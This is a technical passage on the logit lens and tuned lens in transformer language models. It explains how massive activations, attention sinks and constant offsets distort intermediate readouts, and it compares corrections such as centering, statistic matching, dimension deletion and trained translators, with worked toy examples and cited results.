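where $\hat h$ is the normalized input, $u$ is a direction that all these coordinates share, and $\lambda_k$ is a very large constant for coordinate $k$. Most tokens have almost no component along $u$. A token that does gets extreme values in all the affected coordinates at once, and their ratio depends only on the constants $\lambda_k$. The four massive activations that Sun, Chen and colleagues list for LLaMA2-7B fit this account. If the two largest belong to one token, the ratios are $2622/1547 = 1.69$ and $802/477 = 1.68$.

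*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a simpler trigger for massive activations, which appear once a single coordinate of the MLP's input passes a threshold.

Almost any token can trigger massive activations at the start of a text. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every vocabulary item at the first position in seven Llama and Qwen models, at least 98 percent of the tokens developed massive activations. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention layers apply the same linear map to it in every text, and this map turns its state towards $u$. Periods and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in early layers, which has a similar effect.

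Near the end of the network, one or a few layers cancel the massive activations by writing values of the opposite sign. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, this cancellation finishes only in the last layer's MLP, so a lens applied anywhere between the layer that creates the massive activations and that MLP reads states that still contain them.

GPT-2 XL shows the same pattern in the norm of its hidden states. The growth of 4.5 percent per layer excludes the first position, which usually holds a special end-of-text token. There, the norm rises far more steeply in the early layers, levels off, and falls after about layer 35. Blocks usually have difficulty canceling a vector added earlier, but a special token in the first position can attend only to itself. Its state is therefore the same in every text, so later layers can learn exactly what to subtract.

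### Attention sinks

Massive activations are closely tied to attention sinks, which are token positions that receive a head's surplus attention. An attention head assigns a weight to the current token and each earlier one, then adds up vectors computed from those tokens, called value vectors, in proportion to the weights. Softmax makes the weights sum to 1, so the head must distribute all of its attention even when it has nothing useful to add.

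In LLaMA2-7B, as An, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, report, about 95 percent of the positions with extreme activations also receive extreme amounts of attention, but their value vectors are small. If a sink receives the share $p$ of a head's attention, the head's output is

$$p\,v_{\text{sink}} + (1-p)\,\bar v$$

where $\bar v$ is the weighted average of the other value vectors. When $v_{\text{sink}}$ is close to zero, the sink mainly scales the rest of the output down by $1-p$. An and colleagues favour this account because the sink tokens' value vectors are so small. Sun, Chen and colleagues emphasize the other term. They found that sink tokens contribute nearly the same vector at every later position, and concluded that the sink adds a constant bias. The formula allows both effects.

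*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that models made only of softmax attention layers need a sink for a task in which they must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. With one layer, as the error goes to zero, the attention on the first token must approach 1 at every position without a trigger. If ordinary tokens received some of this attention, their value vectors would have to be near zero to keep the output at zero, but the model needs those same vectors to compute the average when the trigger appears. With several layers, the proof guarantees a sink only in at least one layer and at some position. ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to 1, can solve the task with no attention on the first token.

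This proof covers only sinks, and models can have sinks without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in how they normalize. The largest activation was 3,818 in the standard design and 92 in a version that normalized only the queries, the keys and each block's output. That version had about the same perplexity (10.0 against 10.1) and a similar share of heads with a sink (42 against 46 percent).

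The first token in GPT-2 normally has a norm almost ten times that of other tokens, but Baroni and colleagues found that this difference disappears in their versions of the model without LayerNorm. Massive activations therefore seem to be one way of forming attention sinks that suits models which normalize the input to each block.

### What the lens shows at a sink

LLaMA2-13B is the easiest case to calculate, because its massive activations occur only at the first token. Their averages are −1,277.5 and −787.8, and the state has 5,120 dimensions. These two coordinates alone give a scale factor of

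$$s \approx \sqrt{\frac{1277.5^2 + 787.8^2}{5120}} = 21.0$$

A typical coordinate of 0.4 shrinks to 0.02, while the two large ones become −60.9 and −37.6. If we call them $a$ and $b$ and ignore everything else, the lens gives token $v$ the logit

$$z_v \approx -60.9\,\gamma_a W_{va} - 37.6\,\gamma_b W_{vb}$$

Only the two values in this expression depend on the text, and they vary by only about 1 percent between texts. The ranking should therefore be nearly the same for every prompt and favour the tokens with the largest combined weights in two columns of the unembedding. In a model with several sinks, different sink tokens should also give nearly the same readout, because the ratio between the large coordinates is fixed. Sun, Canziani and colleagues confirmed this premise in Llama 2 7B, where the states of different tokens with massive activations varied before the MLP that creates these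 values but had cosine similarities close to 1 afterwards.

However, the favoured tokens may not stand out much. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* found that the large vector an early MLP writes to the first token of LLaMA2-13B lies almost entirely in the 5 percent of directions that the unembedding, with the gain folded in, amplifies least. The entries in the two columns must then vary little from token to token, so the readout could be almost uniform rather than confidently wrong.

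Even a weak effect can decide the ranking, though, because everything else has shrunk too. In the toy model, the state $(2000, 2, 1, 1)$ has a scale factor of 1,000, so "Paris" gets a logit of 0.002 and "Rome" 0.001. If the gain on dimension 1 is zero, "Paris" still ranks first, but a gain of only 0.001 makes "the" tie with "Paris". With a gain of 0.5, "the" gets 58 percent and the other two get 21 percent each.

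No study appears to have published the logit lens's output at these positions. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) studies massive activations and applies the logit lens to intermediate layers, but it reports the lens's perplexity for Wikipedia text as a whole, not for the first token. The near-constant readout is therefore a prediction from the algebra and from measured states. Comparing the lens's top tokens at the first position across a few hundred unrelated prompts would be an easy way to test it.

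In LLaMA2-13B, the last few layers erase the large vector at the first token, then write one that encodes the model's prediction for how a text begins. The algebra also implies that the lens readout at this position would stay almost fixed through most of the network, then change suddenly to a sensible prediction. This could look as if the prediction forms only in the last layers, but part of the jump would come just from removing two coordinates.

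### How one position changes an average

Researchers often average lens measurements over all positions in a prompt. Suppose the readouts for a ten-token prompt have an average entropy of 5 bits at nine positions, while the readout at the first is nearly uniform. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the first readout has an entropy of about 15 bits, which raises the overall average from 5 to 6. If the first readout were confident instead, with an entropy of 1 bit, the average would fall to 4.6. Either shift would begin in the layer where the massive activations appear and end where they vanish, so it could look like a separate stage in the model's processing. In a text of 1,000 tokens, one position could change the average by only about 0.01 bits.

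Long texts dilute a massive activation less effectively when the average involves the hidden states themselves. With the LLaMA2-13B value of −1,277.5, the first token of a 100-token text shifts the average of its coordinate by −12.8. In a text of 4,096 tokens, the shift is only −0.3, but the same value still adds about 400 to the coordinate's variance. Other activations in this model have variances below 1 (standard deviations of 0.6 to 0.8). By these measures, the coordinate would look like a rogue dimension even though it is extreme for only one token in 4,096. The median across tokens would distinguish it from a real rogue dimension.

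Covariances are even more sensitive, because they depend on squared lengths. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues stack the hidden states of a text into a matrix and ask how much of its total squared length lies along the single strongest direction. If the first token has a squared length of $M$ and all the others together have $R$, that share is at least

$$\frac{M}{M+R}$$

Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens and every state except the first has the same length. If the first state is 10 times as long as the others, its direction accounts for at least 9 percent of the total squared length. That minimum rises to 91 percent if the first state is 100 times as long, and to 99.9 percent if it is 1,000 times as long. This could be why two directions dominate the variance in Qwen3-8B, if Holmström and colleagues kept the first token. The first token affects average cosine similarity much less, because that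 measure divides each state by its length and only about 0.2 percent of random token pairs include it.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use a related measure, the entropy of how squared length is distributed over directions, to argue that middle layers compress their representations. (This is unrelated to the entropy of a lens readout.) In Llama 3 8B, the measure fell to 0.02 bits in the middle layers. When they removed the first MLP's contribution to the first token, no massive activation formed and the measure stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits, so most of the drop depends on that token. The removal also eliminated the attention sink, which could change the states of all later tokens, so the experiment does not show how compressed those states are in the unmodified model. Computing the measure on the unmodified model without the first token's row would test that more directly.

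A map fitted to hidden states by minimizing squared error has the same problem. Suppose the first token's state has length 1,000 and the others have length 1. A 1 percent error on the first token adds $10^2 = 100$ to the squared error, as much as predicting zero for 100 other states. The map will reproduce the massive activation very accurately but may reproduce many of the other states poorly.

A low reconstruction error can also be misleading at the first position itself. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a hidden state from a small number of learned directions. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that first positions were by far the easiest to rebuild when the error was measured relative to the state's size. But when the rebuilt states replaced the originals, the model's predictions at those positions became much worse than elsewhere.

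The toy model suggests why. Reconstructing $(2000, 2, 1, 1)$ as $(2000, 0, 0, 0)$ gives a relative squared error of 0.00015 percent but removes all information about "Paris" and "Rome". Once the later layers cancel the 2,000, the vector has no information left for predicting the next token.

### Leaving out the first token

The usual remedy is to exclude the first position. Baroni and colleagues did so when they penalized differences in the scale factor, and the procedure for fitting a Jacobian lens also skips early positions. Excluding the first position removes the massive activations in models like LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, as long as the text begins there. Padding tokens before a text can also have very large norms in GPT-2 XL.

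In other models, excluding only the first position misses some massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, the first period or line break usually has them too. If that token's two massive activations are 802 and 477, its hidden state has a norm of about 930, at least 24 times that of a token whose coordinates are all 0.6 or smaller in magnitude. Even with the first position excluded, one such token can dominate the covariance of a short prompt's hidden states. Massive activations can also occur at common words like "and" in Mixtral and at some digits in dates in LLaMA2-70B. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) finds high norms and sink-like attention in long runs of a repeated word.

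Many tokenizers put a special beginning-of-text token before the first word, which changes the positions a researcher needs to exclude. *House of Cards* (2024) tested LLaMA2-7B on a text starting with "Summer". That word had massive activations without the special token but ordinary ones with it, while the first period kept its extreme values. Adding the token therefore makes the first word readable and leaves only the period to exclude.

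Whether leaving out the special token prevents a sink depends on how the model was trained. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) found that models trained with the special token always in first position lost their sink without it, while models trained without a special token still formed a sink at the first token. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swapped the special token with the sixteenth token in Llama 2 7B and two other models. The special token still acted as a sink in its new position, and the token now in first position became one too.

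A more general method is to compare each state's norm with the median norm in its layer and exclude states far above it. This catches outliers at later punctuation and repeated words, and it keeps the first token in models where that token is ordinary. It also works for Gemma 7B, where Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that all tokens start with high norms and the first becomes an outlier because the norms of the others shrink.

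The cutoff must suit the model, since a factor of 100 would catch the first token in Llama 3 8B but miss it in GPT-2. A norm test also won't find every token that attracts unusual attention. In LLaMA2-13B, *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* identified later tokens that many other tokens attend to. From about layer 13, more of these tokens' content lay in directions that barely affect the unembedding's output, but their states did not resemble the first token's. The logit lens may give poor readouts for such tokens even if their norm is normal.

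## Centering, standardizing and deleting dimensions

Leaving out unusual positions does not help with coordinates that are large at every position. The simplest remedies for those change the hidden state before the lens reads it, using only averages and standard deviations from a sample of text. Suppose the first coordinate averages 20 in one of the toy model's middle layers but only 2 in its last layer, and the other three average 1 in both. The final gain on dimension 1 is 0.5. For the middle-layer state $(20, 2, 1, 1)$, three simple corrections give different readouts:

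| Correction | State after correction | "the" | "Paris" | "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (20, 2, 1, 1) | 54% | 24% | 22% |
| Subtract this layer's average | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 11% | 79% | 11% |
| Set dimension 1 to zero | (0, 2, 1, 1) | 12% | 61% | 27% |
| Swap this layer's average for the last layer's | (2, 2, 1, 1) | 26% | 48% | 26% |

At the last layer, the plain lens already gives the model's actual output, so a correction meant to reveal the model's prediction should change nothing there. Swapping averages changes nothing because it subtracts and adds the same vector at that layer. The other two corrections do change the last-layer output, which is acceptable if the aim is only to see how one state differs from others.

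### The constant offset in GPT-Neo

The logit lens works poorly on GPT-Neo, and the smallest GPT-Neo model's embedding matrix has a large constant offset. Its token vectors have an average length of 11.4, and their mean vector has a length of 11. If the token vectors pointed in unrelated directions, they would mostly cancel and their mean would be short.

We can write each token's vector as $e_t = c + r_t$, where $c$ is the average and $r_t$ is the part specific to that token. Token vectors have a typical length of 11.4 and $c$ has length 11, so $r_t$ has a typical length of about $\sqrt{11.4^2 - 11^2} = 3.0$. Two random tokens have little in common besides $c$, so their average cosine similarity should be about $11^2/11.4^2 = 0.93$, which matches the measured value. Subtracting $c$ lowers the average to about 0.002.

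The offset also makes a projection onto the vocabulary nearly useless. GPT-Neo uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so multiplying token $t$'s vector with the row of token $v$ gives

$$e_t \cdot e_v = c\cdot e_t + c \cdot r_v + r_t \cdot r_v$$

The first term is the same for every $v$, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The second raises the scores of tokens whose specific part points along $c$, whatever the input. Only the third depends on both the input and the candidate. When the candidate is the input token, this term is about $3^2 = 9$. But because $c$ has a length of 11, another token can make up those 9 units if its specific part extends 0.8 further along $c$. In GPT-Neo, the token with the longest vector therefore ranks first for every input. In GPT-2, the same multiplication nearly always returns the input token.

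Subtracting $c$ from the input vector removes the second term, and with it the fixed preference. Subtracting $c$ from the rows of the unembedding makes the rows look far less alike, but it lowers all logits by the same amount and so leaves the preference in place. LayerNorm's mean subtraction does not remove the offset either, because it shifts all coordinates by the same number, whereas centering subtracts each coordinate's own average over many states.

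Because layers only add to the residual stream, the offset remains there until some layer cancels it, and until then it could bias the lens toward the same few tokens in every layer. Belrose and colleagues found a bias of this kind in GPT-Neo-2.7B. For most layers, the KL divergence between the lens's average prediction over many texts and the model's average final prediction was 4 to 5 bits. The average outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits. A constant offset could explain the bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B, but the measurement does not identify the cause, and the embedding figures come from a smaller GPT-Neo.

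### What centering discards

For a hidden state at layer $\ell$ with average $\mu_\ell$, the centered readout is

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell - \mu_\ell)$$

Centering subtracts the average state before the final normalization, so a large constant coordinate no longer adds to the logits or shrinks the other coordinates. It also removes any meaningful information that the layer represents in the same way for every text. For example, if the average state favours common words and the model's predictions depend on that preference, the centered readout will lack it.

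Normalizing after centering also removes the size of a state's difference from the average. Centering turns the states $(20, 2, 1, 1)$ and $(20, 1.1, 1, 1)$ into $(0, 1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0.1, 0, 0)$. Normalization then scales both to the same length, and "Paris" gets 79 percent in each case. A state that barely differs from the average can therefore give a confident readout. Dividing by the original scale factor of about 10 would preserve the difference in size but also the shrinkage, leaving "Paris" with a logit of only 0.10 or 0.01.

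Adding the last layer's average $\mu_L$ gives a readout closer to a prediction:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell - \mu_\ell + \mu_L)$$

The difference $\mu_L - \mu_\ell$ is exactly the average of everything the later layers add. The plain lens sets those updates to zero, and this version sets them to their average. (The tuned lens includes a trained offset for the same purpose.)

An average update is accurate only when the updates are similar across texts. In the earlier example, the toy model's later layers added 3 units for "Rome". If they do this for every text, swapping averages adds the same 3 units, and the readout ranks "Rome" first, as the model's final output does. But if they do it for only a third of texts, the correction adds 1 unit for every text. The state $(0, 2, 1, 1)$ then becomes $(0, 2, 2, 1)$, and "Paris" ties with "Rome", even though the two never tie in the model's final output.

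### Standardizing makes similarities more accurate

Centering removes a coordinate's average but not its variation, so a coordinate that swings between −200 and 200 stays just as large. Standardization also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation across tokens:

$$z_i = \frac{h_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Timkey and van Schijndel tested this and three other corrections on 4,577 word pairs that people had rated for similarity. For each word, they averaged hidden states from 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences, then checked how well the similarities between these averages matched the human ratings.

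| Correction | Agreement with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Subtract the average | Much better in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet |
| Standardize | Best overall, with gains everywhere except BERT's early layers |
| Subtract the average and remove the seven strongest principal components | Usually better, but still poor in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 |
| Replace each coordinate with its rank within the vector | Better in every layer of every model, though often by less |

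Subtracting the average failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet because one to three dimensions there have such high variance that they still determined which pairs looked similar.

These gains do not make standardization a good correction for the logit lens. Cosine similarity doesn't account for which dimensions matter, so giving them all the same spread is a reasonable default. The unembedding's weights already reflect which dimensions matter, because training fitted them to the averages and spreads of the last layer.

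Suppose the toy model's four coordinates have mean zero and standard deviations of 0.1, 2, 1 and 1, and all gains are 1. For the state $(0.2, 2, 1, 1)$, the plain lens gives "Paris" 60 percent and "the" 14 percent. Standardization turns the state into $(2, 1, 1, 1)$, which puts "the" first with 52 percent. The coordinate for "the" is two standard deviations above its mean, but a value of 0.2 is so small that it would hardly affect the model's output. This happens even at the last layer, where the plain lens is exactly right.

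### Matching the last layer's statistics

A more consistent approach gives each coordinate the average and spread it has in the last layer, rather than zero and one:

$$h'_i = \mu_{L,i} + \frac{\sigma_{L,i}}{\sigma_{\ell,i}}\,(h_{\ell,i} - \mu_{\ell,i})$$

The lens then applies the final normalization and the unembedding as usual. At the last layer, this formula changes nothing.

Matching can fix the mismatch between an early state and a gain fitted to the last layer. In the earlier example with gains of 8.2, an early state that lacked the last layer's large coordinate gave "Paris" a probability of 99.9 percent. If the other coordinates have the same statistics in both layers, matching turns $(0, 2, 1, 1)$ into $(20, 2, 1, 1)$, and the probability of "Paris" returns to 61 percent.

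Rescaling the spread can also do harm, because a coordinate may vary more in the last layer only after later layers write new information there. Suppose its standard deviation is 1 at an early layer, and later layers add an update with a standard deviation of 3 that is uncorrelated with the early value. The final standard deviation is $\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2} \approx 3.2$, so matching it multiplies the early deviation from the mean by 3.2. The best linear prediction of the final value would leave that deviation unchanged, because it doesn't help predict the update. Matching therefore inflates minor early variation to the scale of information that hasn't been written yet. RMSNorm would cancel most of this error if every coordinate grew by the same factor, but not if some grew more than others.

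Matching also treats each coordinate separately, so it cannot help when information moves from one direction to another. Belrose and colleagues compared covariance matrices, which record how coordinates vary together, across the layers of Pythia 12B. Two outlier dimensions appeared at layer 4 and dominated the comparison. Without them, the matrices still changed steadily with depth, and the last layer often differed sharply from the ones before it. Correcting these changes requires a full matrix, with about 17 million entries per layer in a model with 4,096 dimensions.

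*The Elephant in the Question* (Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro, 2026) tests a version of matching that produces pictures instead of words, using models that can both answer questions and generate images. When such a model answers "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?", it should represent an elephant without naming it. The method takes the hidden state at a word like "animal" and matches its statistics to those of a chosen target layer. It then replaces "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing" with the result, and the model draws a picture. Three other models judge whether the picture shows the unnamed object.

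The method also sets the state's distance from the target layer's average to a typical value, so, like centering, it discards how unusual the state was. It excludes the first four tokens of each passage from the averages and spreads, because massive activations there could distort them. It sets a lower limit on each coordinate's variance so that the division doesn't greatly amplify coordinates that hardly vary. Both precautions would be useful for a logit lens as well.

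In a second test, a sentence uses one word twice with different meanings, such as a whiskered seal and a wax seal, and the pictures must show both meanings. The table compares matching with inserting the original state unchanged.

| Test | Inserted state | BAGEL | Show-o2 | SenseNova-U1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed object | Unchanged | 10 of 35 | 8 of 30 | 8 of 39 |
| Unnamed object | Matched | 10 of 35 | 15 of 30 | 8 of 39 |
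| Two meanings | Unchanged | 48 of 80 | 52 of 80 | 54 of 80 |
| Two meanings | Matched | 42 of 80 | 59 of 80 | 44 of 80 |

Matching raised the average success rate for unnamed objects across the three models from 25 to 33 percent, but Show-o2 accounts for the whole gain. Matching made the other two models worse at separating meanings. Show-o2 is the only one whose target layer is at the end of the network, which makes it the closest to a logit lens. Its gain is encouraging for matching, but it comes from one model, and an image generator may tolerate errors that would change a ranking of words.

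On the questions that Braun and colleagues used to choose their method, the unchanged state revealed 66 of 140 unnamed objects. Centering it and adjusting only its overall size raised this to 68, and rescaling each coordinate raised it to 75. Rescaling each coordinate therefore seems to matter more than centering, though the differences are small.

### Deleting large coordinates

Deletion sets the largest coordinates to zero, and its effect depends on whether it is done before or after the final normalization. Zeroing the first coordinate of $(20, 2, 1, 1)$ before normalization also restores the scale factor, so the probability of "Paris" returns to 61 percent. Zeroing it afterwards leaves the other coordinates shrunken, so "Paris" gets only 37 percent.

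Since a lens works on a copy of the state, deleting dimensions doesn't damage the model's own computation, but it can remove information that the model uses. The last-layer outlier dimensions of Pythia-12B hold much of its preference for common words, and the model underused those words when the dimensions were removed. A researcher who deletes these dimensions at every layer would get last-layer readouts that no longer match the model's output. Deleting a different set at each layer makes the layers hard to compare, since a word's rank could change only because the deleted set changed.

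Replacing a coordinate with its last-layer average avoids part of this loss. In the toy model, this turns the 20 into a 2, which keeps a moderate preference for "the". But a 22 in that coordinate also becomes a 2, so any information in the variation is lost. Matching the averages would instead turn the 22 into a 4, preserving the difference.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports an experiment on GPT-2 Small that did nearly the opposite of deletion. It fitted a Jacobian lens and kept only the largest 1 percent of the entries in its matrix of averaged derivatives. These entries belonged to two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions. The reduced lens ranked the model's top prediction higher than the logit lens did in 7 of 11 layers, while the full matrix ranked it lower in all 11. However, the reduced lens produced only nine different top tokens across 60 prompts, all of them filler such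 as commas and spaces.

GPT-2's outlier dimensions barely affect its predictions directly, so they don't seem to store a preference for common tokens the way Pythia's do. GPT-2's normalization bias alone could have produced the filler if the reduced lens passed on almost nothing that distinguishes one token from another.

Large components do not always fall on single coordinates, so some methods delete directions instead. The third correction in the word-similarity tests does this by removing the strongest principal components. The number to remove is hard to choose. In RoBERTa's last layer, removing one component worked better than removing seven, while in GPT-2's last layer no number helped significantly. A strong component can also contain useful information, and its strength alone is not enough to tell whether it does.

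### Keeping the last block in the readout

Another approach lets the model correct the state itself. In a 2021 update to *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist reported that a changed decoder helped dramatically with some models. As Belrose and colleagues describe it, this version keeps the last transformer block:

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell + F_{L-1}(h_\ell))\big)$$

Here $F_{L-1}$ is the last block's update, computed from the earlier state $h_\ell$ instead of the block's usual input. The correction requires no fitting and is applied before the final normalization.

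Keeping the last block when decoding earlier states can help because last blocks often make changes that every prediction needs. In some models, they cancel massive activations or add a preference for common words. If GPT-Neo's last block subtracts a constant offset from whatever it receives, keeping the block would remove that offset from earlier states too. But the block is nonlinear and was trained on states that had passed through all the previous layers, so it may respond quite differently to an earlier state.

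Belrose and colleagues call the logit-lens variant that keeps the last block only partially successful. In their example on GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. They also used this variant when they measured a bias of 4 to 5 bits for the model.

The variant also makes it unclear which layer the readout describes. Suppose a state at layer 5 represents "France" and the last block's MLP turns "France" into "Paris". The readout for layer 5 would show "Paris", although no layer up to that point had computed it. Attention causes a similar problem. In the repeated phrase about plasma, the last block's attention might copy the word from earlier in the text into every layer's readout, and "plasma" would seem to be available much earlier than it does with the plain lens. The readout just before the last block always equals the model's output, so predictions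 also appear to settle at least one layer earlier.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, found that keeping a model's final blocks in the readout can make it much better or much worse. They studied Huginn-3.5B, which runs the same four blocks repeatedly and then two final blocks, called the coda. On arithmetic questions such as "(9 + 8) * 2", they read the same hidden states with a logit lens and with a "coda lens" that keeps both final blocks.

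| State read after | Top tokens with the logit lens | Top tokens with the coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| First repeated block | "5", "3", "1" | "answer", "answers", "tru" |
| Fourth repeated block | "inc", "unity", "friendships" | "6", "5", "1" |

In normal use, the coda receives states only from the fourth block. After that block, nearly all of the coda lens's top five tokens were numbers, compared with virtually none after the first two blocks. The logit lens gave mostly numbers after the first three blocks and almost none after the fourth. A researcher using only the coda lens might conclude that numbers first appear late in each cycle, while one using only the logit lens would conclude that they disappear at that point. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether a lens is suitable for each layer.

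## The tuned lens: a trained map for each layer

For each layer, the tuned lens learns a map that converts the layer's hidden states into a form suited to the final normalization and the unembedding. It can help when a layer stores information in a different direction from the one the unembedding reads, whereas matching averages and spreads can't, because that corrects each coordinate separately. Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023, after the logit lens had failed on several models newer than GPT-2.

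### How the logit lens failed

Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens struggled on OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, as well as on GPT-Neo and BLOOM. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top-ranked token was often the *input* token in more than half of the layers. This may correctly show that the hidden state still contains the input token, but it doesn't mean that the model predicts the token will repeat.

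Even plausible readouts can consistently favour some tokens. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues average the model's final probability for each token $v$ over all positions in a large sample of text, which gives $p(v)$. Averaging the lens's probabilities at layer $\ell$ in the same way gives $q_\ell(v)$. The bias is the KL divergence between the two averages:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}$$

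In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens had a bias of 4 to 5 bits. This means it gave a typical token (weighting tokens by $p(v)$) only 1/16 to 1/32 of the average probability the final layer gave it.

Belrose and colleagues use this result to question a common interpretation of the lens, in which successive readouts are beliefs that the model updates as it processes the text. A rational agent can't expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction, because it would already have moved them. But if a lens always gives commas too little probability at layer 10, later layers will predictably raise it.

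A readout can have low bias and still be inaccurate. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 100 percent in half of all texts and "Rome" 100 percent in the other half. A lens would have no bias if it always gave each word 50 percent, or even if it showed the wrong city every time.

### Outliers and drift in Pythia 12B

The bias could come from the constant offset that later layers add on average. Belrose and colleagues also suspected that the same information takes a different form in different layers, which they call representational drift. They looked for it by comparing the layers' covariance matrices. For two matrices $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma'$, the similarity is

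$$\frac{\sum_{ij}\Sigma_{ij}\,\Sigma'_{ij}}{\|\Sigma\|\,\|\Sigma'\|}$$

where $\|\Sigma\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is a cosine similarity for matrices, so it does not depend on how long the hidden states are overall.

A single coordinate with a very large variance can make this measure misleading. Suppose three uncorrelated coordinates have variances of (1, 3, 1) in one layer, (10,000, 3, 1) in the next, and (10,000, 1, 3) in a much later layer. The first two layers have a similarity of only 0.30, although only the first coordinate's variance has changed. The second and third layers have a similarity of almost exactly 1, although the other two coordinates have swapped variances. Without the first coordinate, the similarities are 1 and 0.6.

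Two outlier dimensions that appear at layer 4 of Pythia 12B distorted the comparison of hidden-state covariance matrices across layers. The matrices still drifted apart with depth after Belrose and colleagues removed these dimensions, so outlier dimensions account for only part of the mismatch between early states and the final readout.

Covariances also change when later layers add new information, even if the old information stays where it was, so the drift does not prove that the lens decodes early states incorrectly.

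### An offset, a matrix and a loss

The first part of the correction is an offset. The logit lens sets everything the later layers would add to zero, and Belrose and colleagues replace that zero with a learned constant vector $b_\ell$. The second part is a learned matrix $A_\ell$, which can rescale coordinates and move information between them:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

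The matrix $A_\ell$ and the offset $b_\ell$ make up the translator for layer $\ell$. The logit lens is the special case in which $A_\ell$ is the identity and $b_\ell$ is zero.

The translator acts before the final normalization, so it can correct both distortions caused by a large coordinate. In the toy model, an offset of −18 on dimension 1 turns the state $(20, 2, 1, 1)$ into $(2, 2, 1, 1)$, just as swapping the layers' averages did, and "Paris" ranks first again. A correction to the logits could cancel the preference for "the", but it would also have to undo the shrinkage, which differs from state to state.

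A matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by 0.1 gives the same result for this state, but the two corrections differ when the coordinate changes. If it is 22 instead of 20, the offset gives 4 and the matrix gives 2.2. A matrix can therefore reduce a coordinate's variation as well as its average.

The matrix can also recover information stored in a dimension that the unembedding ignores. Suppose an early layer stores "Paris" in dimension 4, which has zero weight in every token's unembedding vector. For the state $(0, 0, 1, 2)$, the logit lens ranks "Rome" first with a probability of 55 percent. A matrix that moves the value in dimension 4 to dimension 2 produces $(0, 2, 1, 0)$, and "Paris" then ranks first with 63 percent.

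Training fits each translator to the model's own final prediction. At each position, the loss is the KL divergence from the model's final distribution $p$ to the readout, and training minimizes its average:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(p\,\|\,\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)\big]$$

The tuned lens is trained with a distillation loss, meaning that one predictor learns to copy the full output of another. Belrose and colleagues chose it over training on the actual next tokens, which would have rewarded the translator for learning patterns in language that the model itself hasn't learned. The loss also measures errors in the readout rather than in the coordinates, so a massive activation at the first token can't dominate it the way it dominates a squared error.

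Training starts from the logit lens and runs for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens in total. Fitting the translators for every layer of a model takes less than an hour on eight A40 graphics cards. The model stays fixed, and all layers share its original unembedding. For Pythia 12B, which has 5,120 dimensions, each translator has about 26 million weights. Training a separate unembedding for each layer would require about ten times as many weights per layer. Belrose and colleagues tried this and found that it needed far more training and often ended with worse perplexity.

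### Better predictions at every layer

The tuned lens had a lower perplexity than the logit lens across the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Pythia models. Its results also varied less between independently trained models. On BLOOM 560M, the translator helped whether or not both lenses kept the model's last block, so it does more than that block can. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens was also much less biased than the logit lens when both kept the last block.

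*Darkness Visible* (2026) measured how often each lens ranked the correct next token first, using a 12-layer model and 204,800 tokens.

| State read after | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Layer 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Layer 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Layer 7 | 17.0% | 24.6% |
| Layer 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| Layer 11 (last) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The gap is largest around layer 6, at 8.2 percentage points. With both lenses, accuracy rises slowly in the early layers and faster in the later ones, so this conclusion does not depend on the choice of lens.

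Some improvement is unsurprising, because the tuned lens starts out as the logit lens and is then trained on the same quantity that the comparison measures. The low bias also follows largely from the training. If the translator could be any function, the loss would be lowest when each readout equalled the average final prediction over all texts that share the same hidden state. Averaging those readouts over all states would give the model's overall average prediction, so the bias would be zero. A real translator only approximates this, but a low bias is still little evidence of how much information the translator extracts from the states.

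As a harder test, Belrose and colleagues applied translators to layers they were not trained on and measured the increase in loss, which they call the transfer penalty. In Pythia 12B, the penalty was small between neighbouring layers. It tended to be larger between layers with less similar covariance matrices (the rank correlation between penalty and similarity was −0.78).

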